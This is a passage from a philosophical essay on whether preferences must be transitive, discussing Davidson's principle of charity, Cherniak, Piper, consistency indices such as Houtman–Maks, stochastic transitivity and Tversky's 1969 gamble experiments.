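- Minimal rationality: you would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the things that are appropriate.

Minimal rationality is the requirement that remains after ruling out two alternatives. If there were no rationality requirement, Holmes could predict nothing, because a person who believed that the photograph was about to burn might do anything. If the requirement were ideal rationality, then the first time his opponent forgot something, Holmes would have to conclude that she had no beliefs.

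Cherniak points out that no finite creature can be ideally rational, however much time and resources it has, because a single belief has infinitely many logical consequences and nobody can draw them all. Transitivity raises a similar problem. Among 100 houses there are 4,950 pairs to compare and 161,700 trios that might form a cycle. No renter will check them all, so we should expect anyone with enough preferences to have a few cycles.

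Minimal rationality is still a real requirement. Cherniak imagines someone who believes that if it rains the dam will break, that it is raining, and that she lives below the dam. If she never draws the conclusion, however badly she needs it, and never draws any other useful conclusion, she doesn't have those beliefs. Doing a few appropriate things isn't enough, since a creature that moved at random would sometimes do what suited any given set of beliefs. An agent must also avoid doing too many inappropriate things.

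None of this singles out a particular inference or axiom that every agent must respect. Cherniak therefore gives us a reason to accept that preferences require some coherence, but not that they require transitivity. His argument doesn't refute Davidson, who never asked for perfection. "Some, but not necessarily all" covers everything from a little to nearly all, including Davidson's "largely". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes a weak reading of Davidson, on which only very basic logical and conceptual constraints are fixed, from a strong one, on which we must find people as rational and right as possible. The argument supports the weak reading, and the entry notes that even this reading rules out a predominantly irrational creature.

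### Conflict at one time, and the divided mind

If coherence is a condition of having attitudes, it can seem puzzling that anyone is ever irrational. Davidson narrows the puzzle by distinguishing conflict at one time from change over time. A renter who gives three sensible answers in ten minutes and changes her mind about money halfway through has not contradicted herself. Someone who gets a certain proportion of her choices wrong, as a good typist gets a few letters wrong, is not much of a puzzle either. The hard case is someone whose conflicting attitudes are all present and active at the same moment.

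Davidson takes an example from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and, thinking it might hurt someone, throws it into a hedge. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back, and puts it where he found it. He has a reason for everything he does. But suppose he also judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, and he goes back anyway.

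He still has a reason for returning, which is to remove a danger, but we need to explain why he ignores his own principle of doing what he judges best. Davidson answers that the man first weighs his desire to move the branch against the trouble of going back, and judges that the trouble outweighs it. The same desire then causes him to ignore the principle that he should act on that judgment. The desire is a reason to move the branch but not to reject the principle, so one thing in his mind has caused another without being a good reason for it.

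One person's mental state often causes another's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my desire causes you to want a closer look, but it isn't your reason for wanting one, and you may know nothing about it. Davidson suggests that parts of a single mind can affect one another in the same way. He describes these parts as overlapping territories, which we needn't think of as little people. Each has its own network of beliefs and desires, and each must be more coherent than the mind as a whole.

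The renter ranks the houses large, medium, small for comfort and small, medium, large for saving money. Both rankings are transitive, but her overall preferences form a cycle because she puts comfort first when the difference in rent is small and saving first when it is large. Davidson doesn't think that competing desires are enough to divide a mind, since an undivided mind also weighs desires against each other. He would need a divided mind to explain the renter only if she agreed that her preferences ought to be transitive, saw that they weren't, and kept them anyway.

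The proposal has a drawback, which Davidson acknowledges. Under the principle of charity we look for coherence, but if we divide the mind we can leave incoherence unresolved. With enough divisions, we could make anyone's choices coherent by assigning each choice to its own part of the mind, and the claim that agents must be coherent would then rule out nothing. The requirement that each part have its own supporting structure of beliefs and desires prevents this. The renter's preference for the small house can't form a part of her mind without beliefs about rent and other desires that bear on it.

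Gibson attacks this requirement. He describes a part of the mind, modeled on Freud's id, that works by crude wish-fulfilment and is too irrational to meet any of Davidson's standards. Gibson doesn't need Freud to have been right about actual people, because if such a part is scientifically possible, a mental system doesn't have to be coherent. Defenders of charity may answer that what goes on in such a part isn't something the person thinks or wants, but Gibson argues against that distinction. His example damages Davidson's rule about the parts of a mind more than Davidson's claim about whole people. A person with such a part can still be coherent in most of what she believes and does, and Gibson's opponents will say that this is why we count her as a person with attitudes.

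### Do we attribute irrational attitudes anyway?

A more direct objection is that we call people irrational all the time and are understood. Stich, in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, contrasts Aristotle's view that man is a rational animal with the findings of experimental psychology, many of which he thinks would have appalled Aristotle. He then examines an argument that would rule out such findings in advance. The argument, as he presents it, starts from the premise that to attribute beliefs and desires to something is to treat it as a fully rational "intentional system" that believes what it ought to believe, wants what it ought to want, and does what it would be rational to do.

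Davidson claims that when we attribute a belief to someone, we assume that the person is mostly rational. Stich would clearly be right to object if Davidson required complete rationality, since we attribute beliefs to people who reason badly, often to explain their mistakes. But Davidson doesn't require this, so he can accept all of these everyday attributions.

Stich also developed a more radical version of the objection. Ludwig reports that Stich followed Cherniak in imagining people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. If such people are possible, there is no set of simple inferences that every thinker must make. Ludwig replies that these people would have to share our concepts, and that we don't credit someone with a concept if she can't follow the simplest inferences that depend on it. For instance, someone who never sees that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is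 wet" doesn't mean what we mean by "and".

This is a strong reply, and it would help Davidson if transitivity were related to preference as that inference is related to "and". Perhaps something like this is true of the word "better". If a man says that a is better than b and b is better than c, but doesn't see why a should be better than c, we may wonder whether he knows what "better" means. But a person can prefer one thing to another without judging which is better. The renter bases her preferences on comparing pairs of houses, and she can end up with a cycle without misunderstanding any word.

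The hardest cases for Davidson come from psychiatry. In *Delusions and the Background of Rationality* (2005), Lisa Bortolotti argues that people with delusions really believe what they say, and that we can explain their actions by their beliefs and desires, even though they don't meet Davidson's conditions for a rational background. For example, a man with the Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. He may hold this belief against all the evidence, yet never look for his real wife or call the police. His belief is disconnected from many of the beliefs and actions that should go with it, but we still seem to know what he believes.

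Davidson's defenders can reply that we know the man's delusion is about an impostor because of what he still understands. He knows what a wife is, and he knows that an impostor would look like his wife without being her. If he understood none of this, we would have no grounds for describing his delusion that way. I think the reply works, but it leaves little of what was distinctive in Davidson's position.

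Retaining a few concepts is a much weaker condition than being largely rational about one's wife, and it is closer to the condition Cherniak sets.

In *Causation in Psychology* (2020), John Campbell argues that we can imagine how one thing led to another in a particular person's mind, and that this knowledge doesn't derive from general rules. If so, we can understand how a man's grief led him to sell his house without first finding the sale reasonable. An interpreter could attribute a preference to him because she sees how it came about, even if it fits badly with his other preferences. But she has to know what he was grieving over and that he knew he was selling the house, and she can hardly know that without finding some coherence in the rest of his thinking. Campbell's account makes it easier to accept particular irrational preferences, but it remains doubtful that we could attribute only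 irrational preferences to someone.

### What preferences are, and what we can know of them

Interpretationism would let Davidson move from a rule for interpreters to a claim about what preferences are. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis argues that nothing Davidson shows about interpreters justifies this step, because the conditions for attributing a belief correctly differ from the conditions for having it.

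Ellis makes the point with a deliberately old-fashioned theory, on which beliefs are objects that pass before the mind like exhibits in a museum. He thinks the theory is confused, but someone who held it could agree with everything Davidson says about interpretation. Since an interpreter can't see the objects in another person's mind, she would have to assume that the person is consistent and mostly right before she could begin interpreting. It wouldn't follow that the person's beliefs must actually be consistent or mostly right.

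The fact that we understand one another does not show that all thinkers must be largely coherent. Some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that feeling good to sit in is part of what it is to be a chair. According to Ellis, Davidson needs the premise that for any thinker, some possible interpreter could discover his beliefs if she knew everything he would do in every possible situation. Given that premise, whatever must be true of people we can interpret, including that they are largely coherent, must be true of all thinkers.

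Davidson accepted the premise, but others don't. Ellis quotes Colin McGinn, who allows that a person might refuse altogether to let experience shape his beliefs, and says only that we couldn't interpret such a person. John Searle holds that conscious mental states can exist, with all their essential properties, without any behavior.

The premise is more plausible for preferences than for Searle's conscious states. Preferences tend to show in choices, and a preference that would make no difference to what someone chose in any possible situation is hard to distinguish from no preference. But a preference can affect someone's choices without being discoverable from them. A creature might have thousands of preferences that interfere with one another so badly that no interpreter could separate them, even though each affects what the creature does.

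The 1985 argument avoids some of this difficulty because it starts with what makes an attitude the attitude it is and brings in interpreters only later. If a belief about rain is the belief it is because of its connections with umbrellas and wet streets, then a creature without such connections has no belief about rain, not even a hidden one. Ellis allows that Davidson sometimes offers grounds of this kind, which don't depend on interpretation. But they depend on the argument's first premise, and a museum theorist will reject that premise too, since he thinks that each attitude has its content regardless of the person's other attitudes.

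## How an apparent cycle can be explained away, and at what cost

Ellis's museum theorist and Davidson disagree about what a preference is. But if they watched someone make cyclical choices, both would have to decide whether the person's preferences were really cyclical or something else explained the choices.

Take Mr. S., the job candidate in the first published money pump. Davidson and colleagues have a department head offer him three posts, at 1955 salaries:

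- full professor at $5,000
- associate professor at $5,500
- assistant professor at $6,000

He picks full professor over associate, associate over assistant, and assistant over full. In the original story, we know this is because rank matters more to him than $500, but not more than $1,000. Suppose, though, that we have only his three ticks on an answer sheet.

### Five ways to explain one cycle

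He may have changed his mind. Perhaps his landlord phoned just before the last question, and from then on he cared more about money. We can test this by repeating the earlier questions straight away. If he has settled on a new ranking that puts assistant above full, he can't still rank full above associate and associate above assistant, so at least one of those earlier answers should change.

If he repeats the same cycle of three answers, explaining it away takes more changes of mind. A single ranking can fit any two consecutive answers, but never three. Ten repetitions give thirty answers, which require at least fifteen rankings and therefore fourteen changes of mind. If we also shuffle the questions and still get the same three answers, his changes of mind must match the order in which we ask them.

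Or he may not care which job he gets. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that most experiments on transitivity force people to choose even when they have no preference. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would produce a cycle one time in four, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

But indifference between two of the posts isn't enough to explain the cycle. If Mr. S. finds full at least as good as associate, associate at least as good as assistant, and assistant at least as good as full, then transitivity requires him to be indifferent among all three. That makes the explanation easy to test. We can offer him an extra $10 on the associate professorship, which should be enough to make him take it over the full professorship. If he turns it down, he wasn't indifferent. (He may still have no settled preference, because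 he finds rank and money too hard to compare. In that case his answers should vary when we repeat the question.)

We can also show him all three posts together. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) remark that someone with cyclic preferences will be stuck, because for each option he finds a better one, and that this may lead him to revise his preferences. Someone indifferent between the posts should just pick one.

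He may also have ticked the wrong box. Suppose he really ranks the posts full, associate, assistant, and slips on one choice in twenty. He will then produce this particular cycle about 4.5% of the time, so an experimenter with a hundred such volunteers should expect to see it in four or five of them. If his slips are independent, he will produce it twice running only about 0.2% of the time. Experimenters can therefore guard against slips by repeating the choices. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, put each choice to each person 60 times, over 30 sessions, to estimate people's error rates separately from their preferences.

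A misunderstanding usually explains a cycle only if it affects some of the questions and not others. If Mr. S. thought the department head was asking which post he would give up, we would have to reverse all three answers, and that gives another cycle in the opposite direction. To check whether he understood, we can ask him to tell us in his own words what each question meant, or add a question with an obvious answer, such as whether he would prefer the same post at $5,000 or at $6,000. The Stanford experimenters suspected a misunderstanding of this kind in the student who had trouble with the language.

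Finally, he may see the posts differently than we do. If a department pays a full professor $1,000 less than an assistant, he may suspect that something is wrong with the full professorship, although a gap of $500 didn't bother him. Then the full professorship was not the same option in both questions, and there was no cycle. We can test this by removing the grounds for suspicion while keeping rank and salary the same. If he then takes the full professorship, the redescription was good. But if we say only that a full professorship is a different job whenever an assistant professorship is next to it, we predict nothing, and we could explain away any cycle this way.

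These tests depend on one another. When we repeat a question to catch a slip, we assume that Mr. S. hasn't changed his mind in the meantime, and when we repeat it to catch a change of mind, we assume that he isn't slipping. So someone determined to find him coherent can always explain away an apparent cycle.

### Piper's charge that transitivity is empty

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2008), thinks that this makes transitivity an empty requirement. She starts from Davidson's remark that decision theory restricts only a "temporal cross-section" of a person's dispositions to choose. The theory requires a person's preferences to fit together in certain ways at one moment, but allows them to be different at the next.

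In the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper gives the example of Cyril, who prefers F to G on one trial, G to H on the next, and H to F on the third. She applies the principle of charity and infers that by the last trial Cyril has changed his mind about his earlier rankings, so his ranking is transitive at every moment. We can draw the same inference about any series of choices, so no series can show that someone has violated transitivity. Piper adds that charity lets us excuse momentary lapses in the same way.

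Like behavior, logic alone can't rule out the cycle. Piper points out that "Cyril prefers H to F" doesn't logically imply that he doesn't prefer F to H. To get a contradiction, we have to add the principle that nobody prefers each of two things to the other, which belongs to decision theory.

Davidson and his coauthors had used much the same device in 1955. They considered the objection that someone might reasonably prefer x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x later. They answered that if valuations change with time, we can count x now (x₁) and x later (x₂) as different alternatives. The person then prefers x₁ to y, y to z, and z to x₂, which is not a cycle. They didn't seem to notice how many apparent cycles this would explain away. Piper argues that their remedy of treating a preference as a lasting disposition doesn't help, because a man who changes his mind after each choice simply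 has a series of momentary rankings.

In a 1954 survey of research on decision-making, the psychologist Ward Edwards concluded that we could immediately reject the quibble that tastes may change during an experiment. Piper quotes him as saying that unless we assume constant tastes over that period, no experiment on choice can mean anything and "the whole theory of choice becomes empty". Piper disagrees, suggesting that the theory may survive if it tries to explain less, and that if it can't, we should reject the theory rather than the quibble.

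Piper is right that even if a theory would be empty without an assumption, that is no evidence that the assumption is true. But neither Edwards nor anyone else needs to take constant tastes on faith. The Stanford experimenters called students back to check, and most of their answers hadn't changed. This doesn't prove that the students' tastes stayed constant throughout the experiment, but it makes it rather hard to believe that they changed their minds after every question.

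The 1955 remedy also does more than Piper allows. A preference can change even if it is a disposition. But if Mr. S. changes his mind fourteen times in half an hour, then for most of that time he has dispositions that we could test in other ways, for instance by asking him about a lectureship at $6,500. If those tests show no sign of the changes, the only reason to accept the charitable explanation is that it saves transitivity.

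Piper thinks we can't avoid the problem by collecting all the preferences at once. She imagines giving Cyril three buttons, labeled F-G-H, H-G-F and F-G-H-F, and points out that if he pressed the circular one, he could have changed his mind as he read the label. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues more generally that cycles can appear only across several choices. If Mr. S. chooses once among all three posts, we learn only that he likes the one he chose best.

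Piper's argument assumes that people's choices settle what they prefer, so that no preference exists before a choice. But if a preference is an attitude that a choice merely expresses, Mr. S. could have held all three preferences at the same time, before he made the choices that revealed them one by one.

Piper's own solution appeals to memory. In her example, Horace selects F over G and then G over H. Taken literally, his choices rank G lowest and then highest, as if he had changed his mind. We don't read him that way, because we assume he remembers his first choice when he makes the second. This suggests an experiment in which we could print Mr. S.'s earlier answers above each new question and ask whether he stands by them. If he says he does, and still takes the assistant professorship over the full one, a defender of his coherence has to set aside what he tells us as well as what he chooses.

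Piper also limits her charge to options that people rank by a single criterion. She accepts that the psychologist Amos Tversky showed how to identify genuinely intransitive behavior when people weigh several criteria. Mr. S. weighs rank against salary, and Davidson's renter weighs space against rent, so the best-known examples fall outside the charge. But Piper quotes Tversky's admission that, without repetition, "one can always attribute intransitivities to a change in taste". She is plainly right that three choices, made once each, can't establish that someone's preferences are intransitive.

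### How much transitivity rules out

Suppose we do hold tastes and descriptions fixed. We can then say exactly how much transitivity demands. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a person has to pick one option from each pair, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible records of her choices. Each of the n! ways of ranking the options produces exactly one of these records. So if she tossed a coin for every answer, the probability that her choices would fit some ranking is

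n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

Here is what that comes to, along with the probability that her choices would fit a ranking if we let her take back one answer:

| Options | Pairs | Possible records | Chance of fitting a ranking | Chance if we reverse at most one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | about 12% | about 59% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 300,000 |

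With three options, transitivity is a weak test. People who choose by tossing a coin will pass it three times out of four, and when they fail, a single excuse is enough to explain away the cycle. With ten options, passing by luck is practically impossible. A companion paper by Regenwetter and his coauthors, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), therefore recommends using as many options as possible for a strong test.

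If we allowed unlimited changes of mind, every figure in the last column would be 100%, and Piper would be right that nothing was excluded. But with ten options, we can excuse one of a person's 45 answers and still be almost certain to catch someone who answers at random. With five options, about 59% of people who answer at random pass if we excuse one answer, about 98% if we excuse two, and all of them if we excuse three.

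The figures show how much transitivity excludes once we have fixed the auxiliary assumptions, which depends mostly on how many options we use. They don't imply that real people choose at random. Anyone choosing between sums of money will easily pass a test of transitivity, for reasons that have little to do with chance.

### Putting a price on excuses

So rather than asking whether we *can* explain a record away, we should ask how many excuses it would take. The simplest price is the smallest number of choices that we would have to reverse to leave a consistent ranking. (Dropping choices instead of reversing them gives the same number.)

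Armstrong (2006), in *Tournaments*, has an example with four brands of toothpaste. In pairwise comparisons, people judge:

- A better than B and C
- B better than D
- C better than B and D
- D better than A

The choices contain two cycles of three options, A–B–D and A–C–D, and both include the judgment that D is better than A. If we reverse that judgment, everything fits the ranking A, C, B, D, so explaining away the cycles means discounting one choice out of six. No other single reversal would remove both cycles, so that answer is the one to check first.

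Reversing one answer also removes Mr. S.'s cycle, but any of his three answers will do, and each reversal gives a different ranking. The number of reversals measures how much we have to excuse, but not which excuse is true.

Counting cycles can be a badly misleading way to measure how inconsistent someone's preferences are. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 101, except that she prefers 0 to 2. Her preferences contain one cycle. If her only exception is instead that she prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 cycles, one for every number in between. In both cases, reversing one preference would remove every cycle.

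Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, proved that in any complete record of pairwise choices, at least about half fit some single ranking. With ten options, at least 25 of the 45 choices always fit, so removing every cycle never requires reversing more than 20. They also proved that when there are enough options, some records fit no ranking much better than half. A 55% fit is therefore little evidence of coherence, even though the person's choices "mostly" fit a ranking, because some ranking would fit at least half of any set of random choices.

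Economists use a similar measure called the swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2015. It finds the ranking closest to a person's choices and measures how far away it is. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that this ranking may also serve as a guide to what is good for the person. The closest ranking can be hard to find, though, because the definition compares every possible ranking, and ten options have 3,628,800.

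More often, economists study how people spend money at different prices and ask whether the purchases satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you like the first at least as much. If the other was cheaper, you reveal that you strictly prefer the first. The axiom forbids any cycle of these comparisons in which at least one is strict.

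Suppose rice costs $1 a kilo this week and beans cost $2. A shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, for $10. Next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. So she has revealed that she strictly prefers each basket to the other.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe four ways of scoring such a violation. For our shopper they give:

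| Index | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks | The largest share of purchases that we can keep without a conflict | 1/2 |
| Critical cost efficiency | How far we must shrink her budgets to remove the conflict | 0.8 |
| Money pump | The share of her spending that a trader could extract | 20% |
| Minimum cost | The cheapest comparison that we could disregard, as a share of her spending | 10% |

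The trader buys each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sells it to her in the week when she pays $10, making $4 on her total spending of $20. If the difference had been one cent instead of $2, the Houtman–Maks score would still be 1/2, but the other three would be almost perfect. The Houtman–Maks index therefore suits an economist who wants to know how many purchases need an excuse, and the others suit one who wants to know how much the inconsistency costs. The Houtman–Maks index also works for many kinds of choice, with or without prices. Calculating it requires finding the smallest set of purchases to drop, which is very hard for a computer when there are many purchases. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) presents a faster method.

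A consistency score means little unless we know how well a random chooser would do. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment with 50 menus in which people were, on average, 22% of their choices away from perfect consistency, even after allowing for indifference. Among 10,000 simulated people choosing at random from the same menus, the most consistent was 50% (25 choices) away.

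Chen and colleagues give us a reason not to read such a score as a measure of how coherent somebody is. They calculated the consistency of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain from 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases, then had the same people make 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two risky accounts. People's consistency scores in the shop and in the experiment were uncorrelated on all four indices used.

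Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. Their analysis also supports the possibility that some apparent inconsistency comes from changing tastes, since supermarket scores varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Someone who wants stew in January and salad in July has changed her tastes, but the score is calculated as if they were fixed, so some of the change counts as inconsistency. The supermarket score therefore measures some mixture of incoherent preferences and failed auxiliary assumptions, and we can't tell from the score how much of each it contains.

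### The apple, the pear and the cloud chamber

All these measures assume that we know what each person chose. Davidson doubted that we could know this without interpreting what people say. A man who takes an apple and leaves a pear may want the apple, something red, or whatever is on his left. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson admits that repeated tests may make some of these readings more plausible, but says we would still have to know "what he judges to be a repetition of the same alternative". He concludes that a psychologist testing decision theory has to add a theory of how her subjects understand words.

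Suppes compares this to the physicist's problem with the cloud chamber, and it is easy to see what he means if we vary the color and position of the fruit:

| Offer | He wants the apple | He wants red | He wants what is on his left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple left, yellow pear right | apple | apple | apple |
| Yellow pear left, red apple right | apple | apple | pear |
| Yellow apple left, red pear right | apple | pear | apple |
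| Red pear left, yellow apple right | apple | pear | pear |

After one offer we can't tell the three readings apart. After four we can, and nobody has said a word.

Suppes grants that experimenters rely heavily on spoken instructions and that, strictly speaking, we could demand a theory of how people understand them. But then we could also demand a theory of what the physicist does when she sets up her apparatus. No science has ever met that standard, and he says one that did would be "science made in heaven and not on earth".

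His best evidence comes from research on animals. Researchers have learned a great deal about which foods and which strengths of sugar solution animals prefer, without interpreting speech. Regenwetter and colleagues, for example, tested both animals' and people's choices for transitivity. If Davidson were right that we can't identify a choice without interpreting speech, it would be hard to make sense of this research.

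Davidson could reply that animals don't have preferences in the full sense, since he held that a creature without language has no beliefs. Suppes finds his arguments for that unpersuasive, and points out that small children seem to have beliefs about what they can safely try well before they can talk. Animals also make choices that we can predict and check for cycles. If such choices don't amount to preference, then much of what decision theorists measure doesn't either.

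So Suppes is right that testing an axiom doesn't always require interpreting speech. His case is weaker for gambles, which Davidson singled out as especially hard to present without words. Suppes's animal examples use foods and sugar solutions, and he grants that some important class of decisions may require a theory of what people say. Mr. S.'s choice is surely one of them, since it would be very hard to offer a man an associate professorship without using language.

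He is also less successful against the broader worry behind Davidson's example. Our four offers distinguish three readings, but there are endless others. The man may want whichever fruit he has eaten less of today, or whichever the experimenter seems to want him to leave. We can design experiments to eliminate the alternatives we think of, and we think of color, position and price because we would notice them ourselves. A physicist also relies on background knowledge to decide which causes are worth excluding, but she doesn't have to consider a subject's point of view.

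This still falls some way short of Davidson's principle of charity. To design the fruit experiment, we have to assume that the man can tell red from yellow, that he is trying to get something he wants, and that he wants much the same thing for the few minutes the experiment takes. We don't have to assume that his preferences are transitive. We could add a peach, test every pair with the colors and sides mixed up, and find that he always takes the apple over the pear, the pear over the peach, and the peach over the apple.

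## What experiments on people can show

A person offered the same two options twenty times may well choose one fourteen times and the other six, even though nothing has happened to change their tastes. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, attributes this inconsistency to momentary fluctuations in how people evaluate their options.

Transitivity is a condition on preferences that a person either has or lacks, so we can't apply it directly to someone like this, who has chosen both ways. To test it on repeated choices, we first have to restate it as a condition on how often people choose each option. We can do that in more than one way, and much of the dispute over the experiments is about which way is right.

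### Restating transitivity for frequencies

Let P(a, b) be the share of occasions on which someone takes a when she has to pick either a or b. Suppose that P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least 1/2. Then:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a, c) to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(a, c) to be at least as large as the larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c).

If a person takes a over b 70% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, the weak condition requires her to take a over c at least half the time, and the strong condition at least 80% of the time. We would expect the strong condition to hold if every option had a fixed utility and people chose more reliably the further apart two utilities were. Under the weak condition, we count the option a person chooses more often as the one she prefers, and forbid cycles among these preferences. Davidson in effect used the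 weak condition when he pooled each person's choices in the Carlsmith study.

Regenwetter and colleagues show that variability alone can explain a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, which Tversky believed it could not. In their example, a graduate student called Jim meets his advisor three times a week, and each time he offers her a choice of two places from the alumni center (a), the business library (b) and the coffee shop (c). He notices that she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time, and he starts to doubt her rationality.

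Her explanation is that she picks whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Her ranking | a or b? | b or c? | a or c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| Wednesday | b, c, a | b | b | c |
| Friday | c, a, b | a | c | c |

Her ranking is consistent every single day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up the days. (Voting theorists know this as Condorcet's paradox. Three voters with these three rankings would produce a two-thirds majority for a over b, for b over c, and for c over a.)

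The advisor fits what Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model, in which a person always has a consistent ranking and chooses by it, but the ranking can change from one moment to the next. The model allows any mixture of rankings, but it can still be tested because some patterns of choice can't come from any mixture.

To see why, consider three statements: she prefers a to b, she prefers b to c, and she prefers c to a. Any ranking makes at least one of them true and at most two. If all three were true she would have a cycle, and if all three were false she would have the reverse cycle. So however her rankings vary, the three frequencies must add up to something between 1 and 2. Since P(c, a) = 1 − P(a, c), we can write this as

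0 ≤ P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1

which psychologists call the triangle inequality. With up to five options, the mixture model requires nothing more than that every trio satisfy it.

For Jim's advisor, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so her choices are as close to cyclical as a mixture of rankings allows. If someone takes a over b 90% of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, which no mixture of rankings over the same options can produce.

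This second person must have cyclical preferences at least 70% of the time. If she has the cycle for a share q of the time, all three statements are true then, and at most two are true the rest of the time. The three frequencies can therefore add up to at most 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. They add up to 2.7, so q is at least 0.7.

People who satisfy weak stochastic transitivity can still violate the triangle inequality. Jim is thinking of switching to another advisor, who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. The majority choices fit the ranking a, b, c, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. Anyone choosing by distance would have to choose a over c at least 80% of the time.

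### What the 90 percent verdict assumes

The verdict depends on a few auxiliary assumptions, most importantly that the person's rankings vary in the same way whichever question we ask. Suppose Jim had offered his advisor a or b only on Mondays, b or c only on Wednesdays, and a or c only on Fridays. She would have picked a over b, b over c, and c over a every time, and he would have recorded a perfect cycle even though her preferences were consistent on each day. An experimenter can guard against this by mixing up the order of the questions.

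She also has to assume that each option stays the same each time it comes up, since redescribing the options can remove any cycle. And she needs enough repetitions. If we asked Jim's advisor each question ten times, on randomly chosen days, her choices would follow the cycle at least nine times out of ten on each of the three questions in about one in 900 experiments.

The mixture model doesn't allow for slips, because it treats every choice as a true expression of what the person prefers at that moment. Birnbaum points out that slips alone can therefore break the triangle inequality. Suppose someone always ranks the options a, b, c, but slips on 10% of choices between a and b, 10% between b and c, and 30% between a and c. They will choose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. The triangle inequality requires the sum of the first two rates minus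 the third to be at most 1, but here it is 1.1, the same as for Jim's other advisor.

But slips can't explain away the cycle in the person with three 90% frequencies. If a slip is equally likely whichever option she prefers, and she usually chooses the option she prefers, slips move every frequency toward 50%. Her true frequencies must then be at least 90%, so correcting for slips makes the cycle more pronounced.

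### Tversky's gambles

Before 1969, several researchers, including Davidson working with the economist Jacob Marschak, had looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in people's preferences. None had found a significant one. Tversky thought this was because they hadn't chosen options that would provoke violations. He set out to design such options, and made clear that he was asking whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether people are transitive in general.

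He used these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize in figures and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. People can easily see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but they have trouble seeing that one black sector is slightly larger than another. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances differed slightly and the better chance when they differed a lot. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. This is much like the renter's policy of taking the larger house unless the rent is too much higher, and Tversky credits essentially the same example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

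Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, but chose e over a. They returned once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten possible choices twenty times in all, mixed in with choices between other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

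Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and by his calculations the violations were statistically significant for five. Here is how often two of them made each choice in the predicted cycle:

| Choice | Subject 1 | Subject 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 75% |
| b over c | 85% | 80% |
| c over d | 80% | 95% |
| d over e | 85% | 100% |
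| e over a | 85% | 75% |

Tversky also varied the gambles. He gave 36 other students a single session and counted how many met his original selection test. Thirteen did with the gambles above, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps in prize money smaller. It would be hard to explain why the cycles depended on the spacing if they had come from carelessness.

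In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intelligence, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky used a first session to estimate how big a difference in intelligence each student ignored, then created new applicants based on that estimate. Among the fifteen students he selected, 31% of trios were cyclical, compared with the 20% he would have expected if the students' preferences satisfied weak stochastic transitivity.

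In interviews afterwards, nearly all the students thought that people are transitive and ought to be, and some found it very hard to believe that they hadn't been. One was shown his own cycles and replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule the student seemed to have followed, the student called it a reasonable way to make choices.

### How much of the result survives

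Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in twenty years. They found fewer than 25 of a 1985 paper by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne, who had shown that Tversky used the wrong statistical test. By their own test, only one of his subjects significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, use more accurate methods and put the number at three.)

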